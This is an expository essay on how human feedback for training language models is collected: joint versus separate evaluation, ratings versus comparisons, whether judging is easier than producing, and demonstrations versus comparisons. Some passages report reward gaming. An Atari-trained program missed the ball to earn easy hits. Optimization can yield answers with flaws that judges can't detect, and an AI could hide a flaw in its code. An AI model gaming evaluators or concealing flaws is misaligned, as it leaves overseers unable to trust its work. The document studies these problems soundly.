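Joint evaluation may also help people use relevant information instead of a stereotype. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012 working paper, final version 2016), 554 participants acted as employers. In one version of the experiment, employers learned a candidate's gender and how many addition problems the candidate had solved in a first round. They then either hired that candidate or took someone at random from a pool that had averaged 10 correct answers. Employers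 earned a dollar for each problem their employee solved in a second round. Men and women performed about equally well.

Among employers who saw one candidate, 65% hired a man who had solved nine problems, but only 44% hired a woman who had solved ten. Among employers who saw both, 3% hired the man and 57% hired the woman. The percentages for the two groups aren't directly comparable, because employers who saw both had three options instead of two, but the extra option doesn't explain why the preference reversed.

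The experiment also included a word-search task, for which the stereotype favored women. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers chose the below-average candidate in separate evaluation, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation. When the researchers estimated the changes in the influence of scores and gender together, both estimates stayed about the same size, but only the estimate for scores remained statistically significant. The evidence that joint evaluation made employers pay more attention to scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them pay less attention to gender.

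Real promotion decisions show a similar pattern. *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure* analyzes 1,804 decisions at six universities. Black and Hispanic faculty received 9% fewer negative votes from their departments when evaluated jointly rather than separately, after adjustment for research productivity and other factors. The researchers didn't control which candidates were evaluated jointly, so other differences may have contributed. In a survey of 289 professors who had served on promotion committees, only 17% expected joint evaluation to help these candidates.

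In the laboratory experiment, one candidate had solved nine addition problems and the other ten. Seeing the scores side by side made that small difference decisive. Relying on it was useful because scores predicted later performance and gender didn't, but people may give just as much weight to a small difference that doesn't matter later.

### When side-by-side viewing exaggerates

Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people often choose between options side by side but then live with only one, so a difference that looked important during the choice may matter little afterward. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate how happy they would feel on a scale from 1 to 9.

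| Copies sold | Happiness when students saw all four outcomes | Happiness when students saw one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Students who saw only one outcome were happy to sell any copies at all, and the number hardly mattered. Students who saw all four expected to be rather unhappy with 80 copies. Part of this difference may arise because people who rate four outcomes on one scale tend to spread them out.

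The researchers' chocolate experiment is more convincing because it involved real choices. The options were to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a personal success while eating a 5-gram one. Of the students who saw both options, 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. But among students who received one option without knowing about the other, those who wrote about a success were much happier than those who wrote about a failure (2.4 against −0.7 on a scale from −4 to 4). The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it.

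The researchers told another group to pick whichever option would make other students happiest, and 65% of that group also picked the failure and the larger chocolate. This suggests that the first group didn't choose it just because they wanted more chocolate, even if it didn't make them happier.

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 online participants. They replicated the result for poetry books, but not a result about reading through lists of pleasant or unpleasant words. They didn't repeat the chocolate experiment.

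Familiarity limits distinction bias, just as it limits the dictionary effect. When Hsee and Zhang replaced book sales with a professor's grade, joint and separate evaluation gave almost identical results, presumably because students already know how they feel about a B.

### Picking a winner

The prominence effect is a difference between how people match two options and how they choose between them. Suppose a labeler sees an accurate summary of 200 words and a shorter one with a small error. In a matching task, you ask how short the second summary would have to be for the two to be equally good, and the labeler says 80 words. If the labeler then has to choose between the 200-word summary and an 80-word one with the error, neither should have an advantage. But people tend to choose the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, which here is probably accuracy. Tversky,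 Sattath and Slovic described this effect in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988).

The effect can be very large. *The prominence effect in healthcare priority setting* reports experiments in which 1,348 people acted as policymakers choosing between medical treatments. They first matched pairs of treatments, one with better health results and one with a lower cost, so that the two were equally good overall. When they later had to choose, members of the Swedish public picked the treatment with better health results 92% of the time, and experts 84%. If 92% of labelers chose one answer over another, the Bradley–Terry model would score the winner 2.4 units higher, even if the same labelers had just called the two answers equally good.

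Asking people how much better their preferred option is probably wouldn't solve this problem. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favored the most important attribute when they judged the strength of their preference, much as they did when they chose. Ratings favored that attribute less than choices did, but more than matching did. These results don't show which task reveals what people want. Someone who refuses to trade health for money may have a good reason that a matching task doesn't capture.

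A third option can also change which of two others people choose. Suppose summary A is more accurate and summary B is shorter. Now add C, which is a little longer and less accurate than B but still shorter than A. B is better than C in both accuracy and length, while A is better only in accuracy, and this tends to draw people toward B. Researchers call this the attraction effect. Simonson and Tversky (1992) explained it by proposing that people judge a trade-off by comparing it with the others available. They also proposed that people avoid extreme options, which would make an option more attractive when it falls in the middle.

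An ordinary pair has no third option, so these effects matter more when labelers rank several answers at once. Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026) argue in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* that naming a price reminds people of outside standards, such as what similar products cost. Fixed anchors might similarly protect ratings, but this is a guess because their theory is about money.

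### Can preferences go in circles?

Comparisons can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whereas ratings always produce an order. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky found such cycles with a series of gambles in which the prize fell slightly at each step and the odds of winning rose slightly. Some people chose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, because the odds looked nearly the same. They chose the better odds when the gambles came from opposite ends, because the difference was obvious. Tversky had selected the participants because their earlier choices suggested this pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

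Later researchers disputed whether such choices show truly circular preferences. Suppose someone's taste varies from day to day, so that they rank the options A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. They will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A just as often, although their preferences are consistent on any given day. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and concluded that many of the results were compatible with preferences that vary but are consistent at any one time.

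A group of labelers with these three rankings would produce the same cycle. The Bradley–Terry model would then give all three answers the same latent quality and predict an even split on each pair, although the labelers would split two to one. But cycles may be a minor problem for individual judges, since they almost never occurred in the experiment with search results.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers

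In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for similar disagreements in feedback on language models. People rated answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on a scale of 1 to 7. In a separate task, people compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences and checked whether they matched the direct comparisons.

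| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favored the same answer | 27% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45% |
| The formats favored opposite answers | 14% |

The two formats gave different results for 59% of pairs, but most of these cases involved a tie. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, which is still low because coin flips would agree 50% of the time.

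Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of this. When people compared pairs, one person matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because a majority of three is less noisy than one person, but the 59% is not good evidence that people value different things when they compare. The pairs on which the formats disagreed were also closer in quality, as you would expect if the disagreement were noise.

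Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators focused on different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them, but they give conflicting accounts of how. According to their abstract, annotators gave denser answers higher ratings but preferred accuracy when comparing. In the example they discuss in the main text, annotators preferred the denser answer when comparing and penalized it when rating.

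The format made a clearer difference when people judged trained models. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to supply ratings and comparisons, and trained a reward model on each. For every prompt, Alpaca then wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the best. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. With only 553 prompts, the difference between 4.3 and 5.0 is too small to show that ratings favor a model trained on ratings. But most of the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared when people rated answers instead of comparing them. In the translation experiments, by contrast, the format rarely changed which of two systems won.

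### Which mode matches use?

A chatbot user usually sees one answer at a time, which seems to be a reason for labelers to evaluate answers separately. If they prefer an answer because of a difference that nobody would notice without seeing the other answer, training on that preference may do little for users.

But users can benefit from differences that they can't judge. Someone who buys the dictionary with 20,000 entries is more likely to find the term they need, even if they don't know how many entries a good dictionary has. An answer about a medicine may leave out a dangerous interaction, and a user or labeler who sees only that answer could be satisfied with it. A labeler who sees it next to a more complete answer is more likely to notice the omission.

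Whether labelers should see one answer or two therefore depends on how the difference between answers affects the user. For tone or formatting, much of the benefit comes from the experience of reading the answer, so ratings from people who see one answer are closer to what users experience. For correctness and completeness, the consequences matter more than how the answer feels, and seeing two answers can help, but only if labelers can tell which one is correct and aren't swayed by length or a confident tone.

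Many users also fall between the two modes. They remember earlier answers, and some ask another chatbot the same question. Someone who has just read a better answer elsewhere may be dissatisfied with an answer that a labeler would have rated highly when seeing it alone.

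## Is judging easier than producing?

The usual reason for preferring comparisons to demonstrations is Lambert's claim that judging answers is far easier than writing good ones.

"Easier" could mean that judging takes less effort, that it needs less skill, or that people do it accurately enough to rely on. A restaurant customer can tell from one spoonful that the soup is too salty, which takes less effort than making soup and doesn't require knowing how to cook. But the customer can't taste whether the soup will make them ill. Only accuracy justifies replacing demonstrations with comparisons, because judgments that take little effort or skill are no substitute for good examples if the judges share a mistake that averaging can't remove.

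### Less effort, and often less skill

Judging usually takes less effort than producing. Wu and colleagues' labelers took more than twice as long to write a summary as to compare two. The gap is much larger in research. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, estimates that a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes over 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend a combined total of about 12 hours on it.

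Leike also gives examples where judging needs less skill. Soccer fans can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. But the fans have a scoreboard, and the shoppers can try the phones or read reviews by people who have. For nutritional supplements, where checking the contents takes laboratory equipment, Leike notes that low-quality products often flood the market. He also leaves open how much easier it is to evaluate code than to write it if you aren't allowed to run it. Labelers comparing two long answers often have no outside indicator of which is better, either.

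### Rejecting your own argument

Ideally, a test that separates judging from producing would have the same person do both with the same piece of work. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues did this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). They gave 237 people on Mechanical Turk five logic problems with five possible answers each, and asked them to explain their choices. They then showed each problem again, with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant, and let people change their minds.

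For one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and told the participant they had originally given a different answer. About half later said they had noticed the switch. Of those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, and the share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

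A second experiment, with 174 people, gave almost the same results. This time participants first answered quickly, then wrote an argument and could revise their answer. Those who didn't notice the later switch abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (24% and 20%) when they wrote their arguments, so writing didn't help them. They became more discerning only when they thought the argument was someone else's.

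The rise from 41% to 62% makes their judgment look better than it was. Most of these participants had started with a wrong answer, and the researchers then presented the right one as theirs, so they could end up right just by keeping the answer they had supposedly given. If they had rejected 56% of right and wrong arguments alike, 51% would still have ended up right. 62% is also low for what was nearly a choice between two answers, one of them right. People judged these arguments better than they produced them, but still not accurately.

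### When a program does the checking

With known methods, solutions to some mathematical problems are much easier to check than to find. You can check a completed sudoku by going through its rows, columns and boxes, but the time needed to solve one can grow explosively with the size of the grid. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes the P versus NP problem intuitively as the question of whether everything that is efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Most computer scientists think it isn't. But the problem concerns only solutions that a mechanical procedure can check, so even a proof that finding is harder wouldn't show whether people can recognize a good essay.

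Computers can now check some of the hardest proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so it rejects invalid arguments, even persuasive ones.

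Here a program does the judging, and it is accurate enough to rely on. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, since Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Checking the statement can be much less work than reading the proof. For another set of AI-generated results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages.

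### Groups that overlook their best ideas

Nothing like Lean exists for creative ideas, and people seem surprisingly bad at picking out good ones. In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) had 42 groups of three students suggest ways to improve teaching in their psychology department and then select the best ideas. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) describes the experiment in more detail. Some groups worked together. In others, each member worked alone and the researchers pooled their ideas. A trained rater scored every idea for originality and feasibility, and the researchers counted an idea as good if it was above average on both.

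Students who worked alone produced more ideas per group (57 vs. 27) and more good ones (13.1 vs. 4.2), but they didn't select better ones. In both conditions, the selected ideas scored about the same as all the ideas the students had produced, so drawing ideas at random would have worked nearly as well. The students were still satisfied with their selections. The number of good ideas available had almost no correlation with the originality (0.02) or feasibility (0.09) of the selected ones.

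Judging their own work may not explain why the students chose poorly. In a follow-up, 30 other students chose from lists that someone else had written, and they did no better, even when Rietzschel told them to look for originality and feasibility. An experiment this small could have missed a moderate improvement. The students also said they had picked ideas they wanted to see implemented, so they may have been judging something that the rater didn't score. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014), a later review, reports that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones, which is sensible if they have to carry the ideas out but is a shared bias if the goal is originality.

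Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, measured quality more thoroughly. They asked 44 product design students to invent products for other students, which yielded 443 ideas. At least 20 business students then rated the business value of each idea, and at least 44 potential customers rated how likely they were to buy it. The table shows the results for teams of four who worked together for half an hour and then had five minutes to agree on their five best ideas.

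| Outside rating, from 1 to 10 | All the teams' ideas | Each team's five best | The five each team picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business value | 4.52 | 5.18 | 4.77 |
| Likelihood of buying | 4.58 | 5.30 | 4.63 |

The ideas the teams picked were somewhat better than average in business value, but barely better in likelihood of buying. In another condition, students worked alone before meeting as a group, and their own rankings correlated at only 0.16 with the ratings of business value and 0.18 with likelihood of buying. The teams' correlations were about 0.08 and 0.10, but each team ranked only the five ideas it had already picked, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it told good ideas from bad ones.

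Both experiments used other people's judgments as the standard of quality, so they don't show that people can't recognize a good idea. Girotra and colleagues trusted the average of many independent ratings, but found that a few people who had just produced the ideas were unreliable judges of them. Labelers are in a better position, since they usually compare answers they didn't write.

### Circus managers and conference reviewers

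Professional judges can also be poor at recognizing good new work. Berg (2016, *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*) asked 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, then compared their predictions with the reactions of 13,248 people. Creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts better than managers did, but they judged their own acts poorly. The managers did no better than the general public, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*.

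Most of the managers had once been creators (Lee, 2016), so lack of experience doesn't explain their mistakes. Lee also describes a laboratory experiment in which Berg randomly assigned people either to invent products or to describe criteria for evaluating them. When everyone then ranked four other product ideas, the inventors were more likely to put the best one first. Producing may therefore make people better judges. The two abilities are also correlated in language models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reports rank correlations of up to 0.97 between them across 15 models, with GPT-4o as the standard for both.

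Predicting what an audience will enjoy is harder than saying what you enjoy, so Berg's results apply more to labelers who have to guess what users will want than to labelers who report their own preferences.

NeurIPS tested its reviewers in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) reports the 2014 results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 disagreement rate. Expected disagreement and kappa follow from the acceptance rates, which NeurIPS published for 2021.

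| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Expected disagreement if both decided at random | 39% | 35% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Leike calls the 77% agreement in 2021 incredibly high, given how little time reviewing takes, and compares it favorably with the 70–80% agreement between OpenAI's labelers. But committees that each reject about 77% of papers at random would agree 65% of the time. Two labelers choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time, so 70–80% agreement on such choices gives a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6, higher than the committees' 0.34.

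The reviewers detected some signal in about 12 hours, which supports the claim about effort. The experiment is weak evidence about skill, because reviewers are usually researchers who write such papers themselves. It also doesn't measure accuracy directly, since two committees could both accept a bad paper. Authors are no more reliable as judges of their own papers. NeurIPS's *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* describes a survey in which authors vastly overestimated their chances of acceptance.

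### How accurate is accurate enough?

A poor judge can still be useful if judging is cheap enough to apply to many candidates. Suppose a model writes n answers and a judge picks the one that looks best. Let r be the correlation between how good an answer looks to the judge and how good it really is. If both follow bell curves, the chosen answer will on average be better than a typical answer by

r × m(n) standard deviations

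where m(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a standard bell curve lies above the mean, on average. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Suppose a skilled writer's demonstrations are one standard deviation better than the model's typical answer. A judge with r = 0.8 can match them by choosing the best of six answers. If r is 0.16, about what it was when the design students ranked their own ideas, the judge would need billions of answers. With two answers to choose from, even a perfect judge gains only 0.56 standard deviations. Whether choosing can replace writing depends on how good the judge is, how good the writer is and how many answers the model can produce.

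### Christiano and Wentworth

In this formula, more candidates always help. That assumption is central to a dispute between Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. In a 2022 online exchange, they discussed whether AI systems could do alignment research (research on making AI do what people intend) while people only evaluate the results.

Wentworth argued that evaluating is no easier than producing when the main difficulty is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once someone optimizes for it. If you search for answers that satisfy a judge, you will find good answers, but also answers with flaws the judge can't see. Suppose 1% of answers have a hidden flaw that also makes them look better than all the others. A judge who picks the better-looking of two answers will choose a flawed one about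 2% of the time, but one who picks the best-looking of a hundred will do so about 63% of the time, even if they judge all the other answers perfectly.

Christiano replied that it is unclear how serious this problem is for alignment research, and that evaluating is much easier than producing in many fields. Mathematics is the most obvious example, but he also sees a large gap in physics and computer science, even where nobody has stated the problem formally. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle.

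Wentworth thinks evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because researchers have precise concepts that capture what they care about. He expects evaluation to be hard wherever such concepts are missing, even within physics. Christiano doubts this explanation. He thinks people can also recognize a good concept more easily than they can invent one, and that evaluation can be hard and still be easier than production.

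Christiano and Wentworth are partly arguing about different claims. Christiano mostly argues that judging takes less effort and skill than producing, while Wentworth argues that it isn't accurate enough. Both can be right about the same task. In cryptography, following a published attack on a cipher is easier than discovering it, but experts who find no attack still can't be sure that none exists.

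For some tasks, producing is easier than judging. Anyone who can program can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The programmer can stick to code they understand, while the judge has to handle any program. Leike also concedes that if an AI system may have hidden a flaw in its code, rewriting the code yourself could be easier than finding the flaw.

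Christiano's argument fits tasks where a good answer comes with something the judge can check, such as a proof, a calculation or a program that can be run safely. Wentworth's fits tasks where success is hard to define or shows up only years later, such as strategic advice, and tasks where the producer is trying to get a bad answer accepted. Many answers that labelers compare fall in between. A labeler can check each claim in a summary against the passage, but may not notice what the summary leaves out. Training can also move a task from Christiano's category toward Wentworth's, because rewarding a model for winning comparisons optimizes it to satisfy the judge.

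## What models learn from demonstrations and from comparisons

A model might learn more from a demonstration than from a comparison, even when people are better at judging outputs than producing them. A demonstration carries more information because the demonstrator chooses from everything they could have done, while a judge chooses between only two options. How much of that extra information is useful depends on the demonstrator's skill.

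### One formula for both

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of act. In both, a person picks an option c from a set, and is more likely to pick options they value highly:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward, which plays the same role as latent quality, and the sum covers every option c′ in the set. β measures how reliably the person picks good options. At β = 0 they pick at random, and with a very large β they always pick the best.

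In a comparison, the set has two options, and with β = 1 the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, the set contains everything the person could have done, such as every summary they could have written.

A choice among n options provides at most log₂ n bits of information. If a labeler could have written any of 1,024 summaries, their demonstration can provide up to 10 bits, while a comparison can provide only 1. Ten comparisons could provide as much as the demonstration if each ruled out half of the remaining summaries. This is possible if the summaries differ only in length and the labeler has an ideal length in mind, because comparing two neighboring lengths shows whether the ideal is longer or shorter. But if the summaries have nothing in common, each comparison rules out only one, so finding the best takes 1,023 comparisons. Based on Wu and colleagues' figures, even ten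 comparisons would take about 18 minutes, compared with 6.5 minutes for one demonstration.

Many comparisons provide less than one bit of information. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person teaches a robot to cross a room with a rug. If the person compares two routes that both end at the goal, the robot can learn whether to avoid the rug, but not that it should reach the goal. It can learn both from a demonstrated route, because the person could have stopped somewhere else.

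A drawback of demonstrations is that they don't show the options the demonstrator rejected. If a labeler writes a short summary because they ran out of time, a system that assumes they could have written a longer one will wrongly infer that they like short summaries. People also don't always do what they would want a machine to do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they themselves drive.

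Demonstrations also contain little information about which mistakes matter. Stiennon and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, since both depart from the labeler's text. A labeler who compares two summaries can penalize the invented fact and ignore the synonym.

### When limited skill reverses the advantage

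Only a perfect demonstrator can provide all 10 bits. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people with different values of β in a small navigation game. They calculated how much a robot could learn from the most informative demonstration or comparison it could ask for. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high and less informative when it was low, even though each simulated person had the same β for both.

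They explain this with a toy example in which a few options reveal clearly what the person wants and many others reveal very little. An unreliable demonstrator usually ends up with one of the uninformative options, but a comparison can be limited to two revealing options. In this example, the advantage switches from comparisons to demonstrations at about β = 1.

The switching point depends on the options. In a simpler version, suppose there are 1,024 possible answers. The developer knows that the person wants one of four particular answers, but not which one. The wanted answer has a reward of 1, and all the other answers have a reward of 0. The person can either write any of the 1,024 answers or compare two of the four.

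| β | Writes the wanted answer | Picks it when it is in the pair | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 88% | 0.01 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 5 | 13% | 99% | 0.24 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 6 | 28% | 99.8% | 0.55 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 10 | 96% | over 99.9% | 1.91 bits | 0.50 bits |

Comparisons work better than demonstrations until β is almost 6, when the person would write the wanted answer about a quarter of the time. But they work well only because the developer already knew which four answers to ask about. Fewer than 1% of random pairs from all 1,024 answers would include any of those four. Language models can narrow the options by writing plausible candidates, which is a good reason to train them on some demonstrations before collecting comparisons.

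People may also be more reliable at one task than the other. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals in the navigation game. The participants' comparisons were almost perfect and their demonstrations were less reliable, but the researchers had deliberately made the controls slippery. The experiment therefore shows that people can compare more reliably than they demonstrate when demonstrating is hard, but it doesn't show how often demonstrating is hard.

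If a system overestimates β, it will mistake people's errors for preferences. In one simulation, the demonstrator was short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments. A system that assumed β = 1 lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behavior, while one that first estimated β from demonstrations of a known goal lost 11%.

### Backflips and Atari games

Comparisons are especially useful when people can recognize good performance but can't demonstrate it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person would struggle to steer the robot through a backflip or write a formula that rewards one, so the researchers watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and chose the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could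 do one backflip after another and land upright.

The researchers didn't also train a robot on demonstrations, so the experiment shows only that comparisons can be enough. They did test comparisons against ratings, using simulated robot tasks with known scores. One reward model learned from the exact score of each clip, and another learned only from which of two clips had scored higher. Comparisons worked much better, even though they contained less information and neither kind of data had any noise. The researchers think this was because the scores varied so much in size that the network struggled to predict them. In Atari games, where they limited the size of the scores, neither kind of data was consistently better.

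*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested demonstrations and comparisons, separately and together, on nine games. An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each game. The researchers then collected up to 6,800 comparisons of clips from the program being trained. In most runs, a second program made the comparisons by checking which clip had earned more points. The table shows average scores for six of the games.

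| Game | Expert tester | Comparisons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

For the last column, the researchers also generated extra comparisons automatically, by preferring the tester's clips to the program's early attempts.

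Training on both demonstrations and comparisons beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, where comparisons helped only when automatic ones were included. Demonstrations helped most in games where a beginner rarely scores by chance, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Without demonstrations, almost every pair of clips in such a game shows two equally unsuccessful attempts. Demonstrations made the results worse in Enduro, which the tester played poorly. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

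The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement over imitation came from comparisons, because the program that only imitated the tester never practiced, while the others played for 50 million steps and learned from the results.

Comparisons by human judges also led to clearly lower scores in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong than comparisons by the program that checked the points. They led to higher scores only in Beamrider. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Missing the ball was therefore sometimes worthwhile for the trained program, because it got an easy hit when play restarted.

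### Summaries and instructions

Stiennon and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts as demonstrations. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons over the users' summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only on the users' summaries, over the users' own 43% of the time. Summary length explained about a third of the advantage of training with comparisons when both models had 6.7 billion parameters.

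The two methods differed in several other ways. The comparison-trained model had already learned from the same Reddit summaries. It then received almost 65,000 comparisons, which took labelers thousands of hours, and went through reinforcement learning. The labelers had also learned the researchers' criteria for a good summary, which the Reddit users had never seen. A model trained on summaries written by these labelers might have done much better than 43%.

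InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, extended this approach to general instructions. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write answers and rank the models' answers. In the best-known result, labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had received neither demonstrations nor comparisons, so this doesn't show which of the two helped. Models trained only on the demonstrations did better than GPT-3 but worse than models that also learned from comparisons. Unlike the Reddit users, the contractors wrote their demonstrations specifically to train the models, but the final models still had more human data and more training than the demonstration-only models.

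Wu and colleagues came closest to a fair test, because the same labelers wrote and compared summaries. They found that once they had 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons were about as effective as further demonstrations. After 10,000 to 20,000, additional comparisons were far more efficient. This would make sense if a model first needs demonstrations to write plausible summaries, and comparisons then help it choose among them. But only the comparisons were used with reinforcement learning, so the result applies to the whole training method and not just to the labels.

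### Can imitation surpass the demonstrator?

Ibarz and colleagues state that a model can't significantly exceed human performance by imitation. That is reasonable to expect if the model copies one person's behavior, including the mistakes. But a model that learns from many people can average out mistakes they don't share.

Suppose many chess players face the same position. Each has a 40% chance of finding the best move, and otherwise picks one of six worse moves, each with a 10% chance. A model that imitates them perfectly will also play the best move 40% of the time. But developers can make the model favor its most probable moves by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The best move then gets a probability of 73% at T = 0.5 and 98% at T = 0.25, although the model has learned nothing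 new.

*Transcendence* (2024) reports this effect in real chess models. At a low sampling temperature, the models played better than the people whose games they learned from. The paper attributes the improvement to removing errors and presents no evidence that the models developed new abstract reasoning.

Lowering the temperature, like averaging ratings, removes noise but leaves shared bias. If 50% of the players fall into the same trap and only 40% find the best move, the model will fall into the trap more often as the temperature drops. At T = 0.25 it would do so about 71% of the time, however the other 10% are split among other moves.

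Stiennon and colleagues found that one imitation model did worse than human-written summaries and another did better. The larger imitation model lost to the Reddit users' summaries even at temperature zero, the setting used for all models in the final evaluations. But on news articles, labelers preferred another imitation model's summaries to the human-written ones it had learned from. That model copied heavily from the articles, and the human-written summaries were a weak standard, since labelers preferred even the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary.

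A model can also surpass a demonstrator by inferring what they were trying to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then practices to get more of that reward. If a driver keeps aiming for the inside of a bend and missing, the program may infer the goal and learn to reach it more reliably. Learning from demonstrations therefore doesn't necessarily have the same limit as imitating them. Learning from comparisons is limited too, because the judges must be able to recognize better performance.

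### Why the detour through a reward model helps

Models trained on comparisons often do better when developers train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning than when they fit the language model directly to the comparisons. This is puzzling because, by the data-processing inequality, neither the reward model nor the answers the language model generates during reinforcement learning can add information about people's preferences.

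*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) considers several explanations and finds the most support for one based on a gap between generating and verifying. On many tasks, a function that recognizes good answers is simpler than one that writes them, so a network can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then narrows the search to language models that score well under a fairly simple recognizer. Fitting the language model directly to the comparisons doesn't narrow the search this way.

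This resembles the claim that judging is easier than producing, but it concerns what networks can learn rather than what people find easy. It also contrasts two ways of using the same comparisons, so it doesn't show that comparisons are better than demonstrations. Developers could train a reward model on demonstrations too, and some of the advantage that researchers attribute to comparisons may come from training with a reward model.

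### Giving each kind of feedback the same training

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) removed much of this difference in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* by training a reward model on each of six kinds of feedback and then using reinforcement learning every time. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of the program's behavior, descriptions (which give a value to a group of similar situations), and comparisons between such groups. The researchers turned demonstrations into comparisons by treating each one as better than random behavior.

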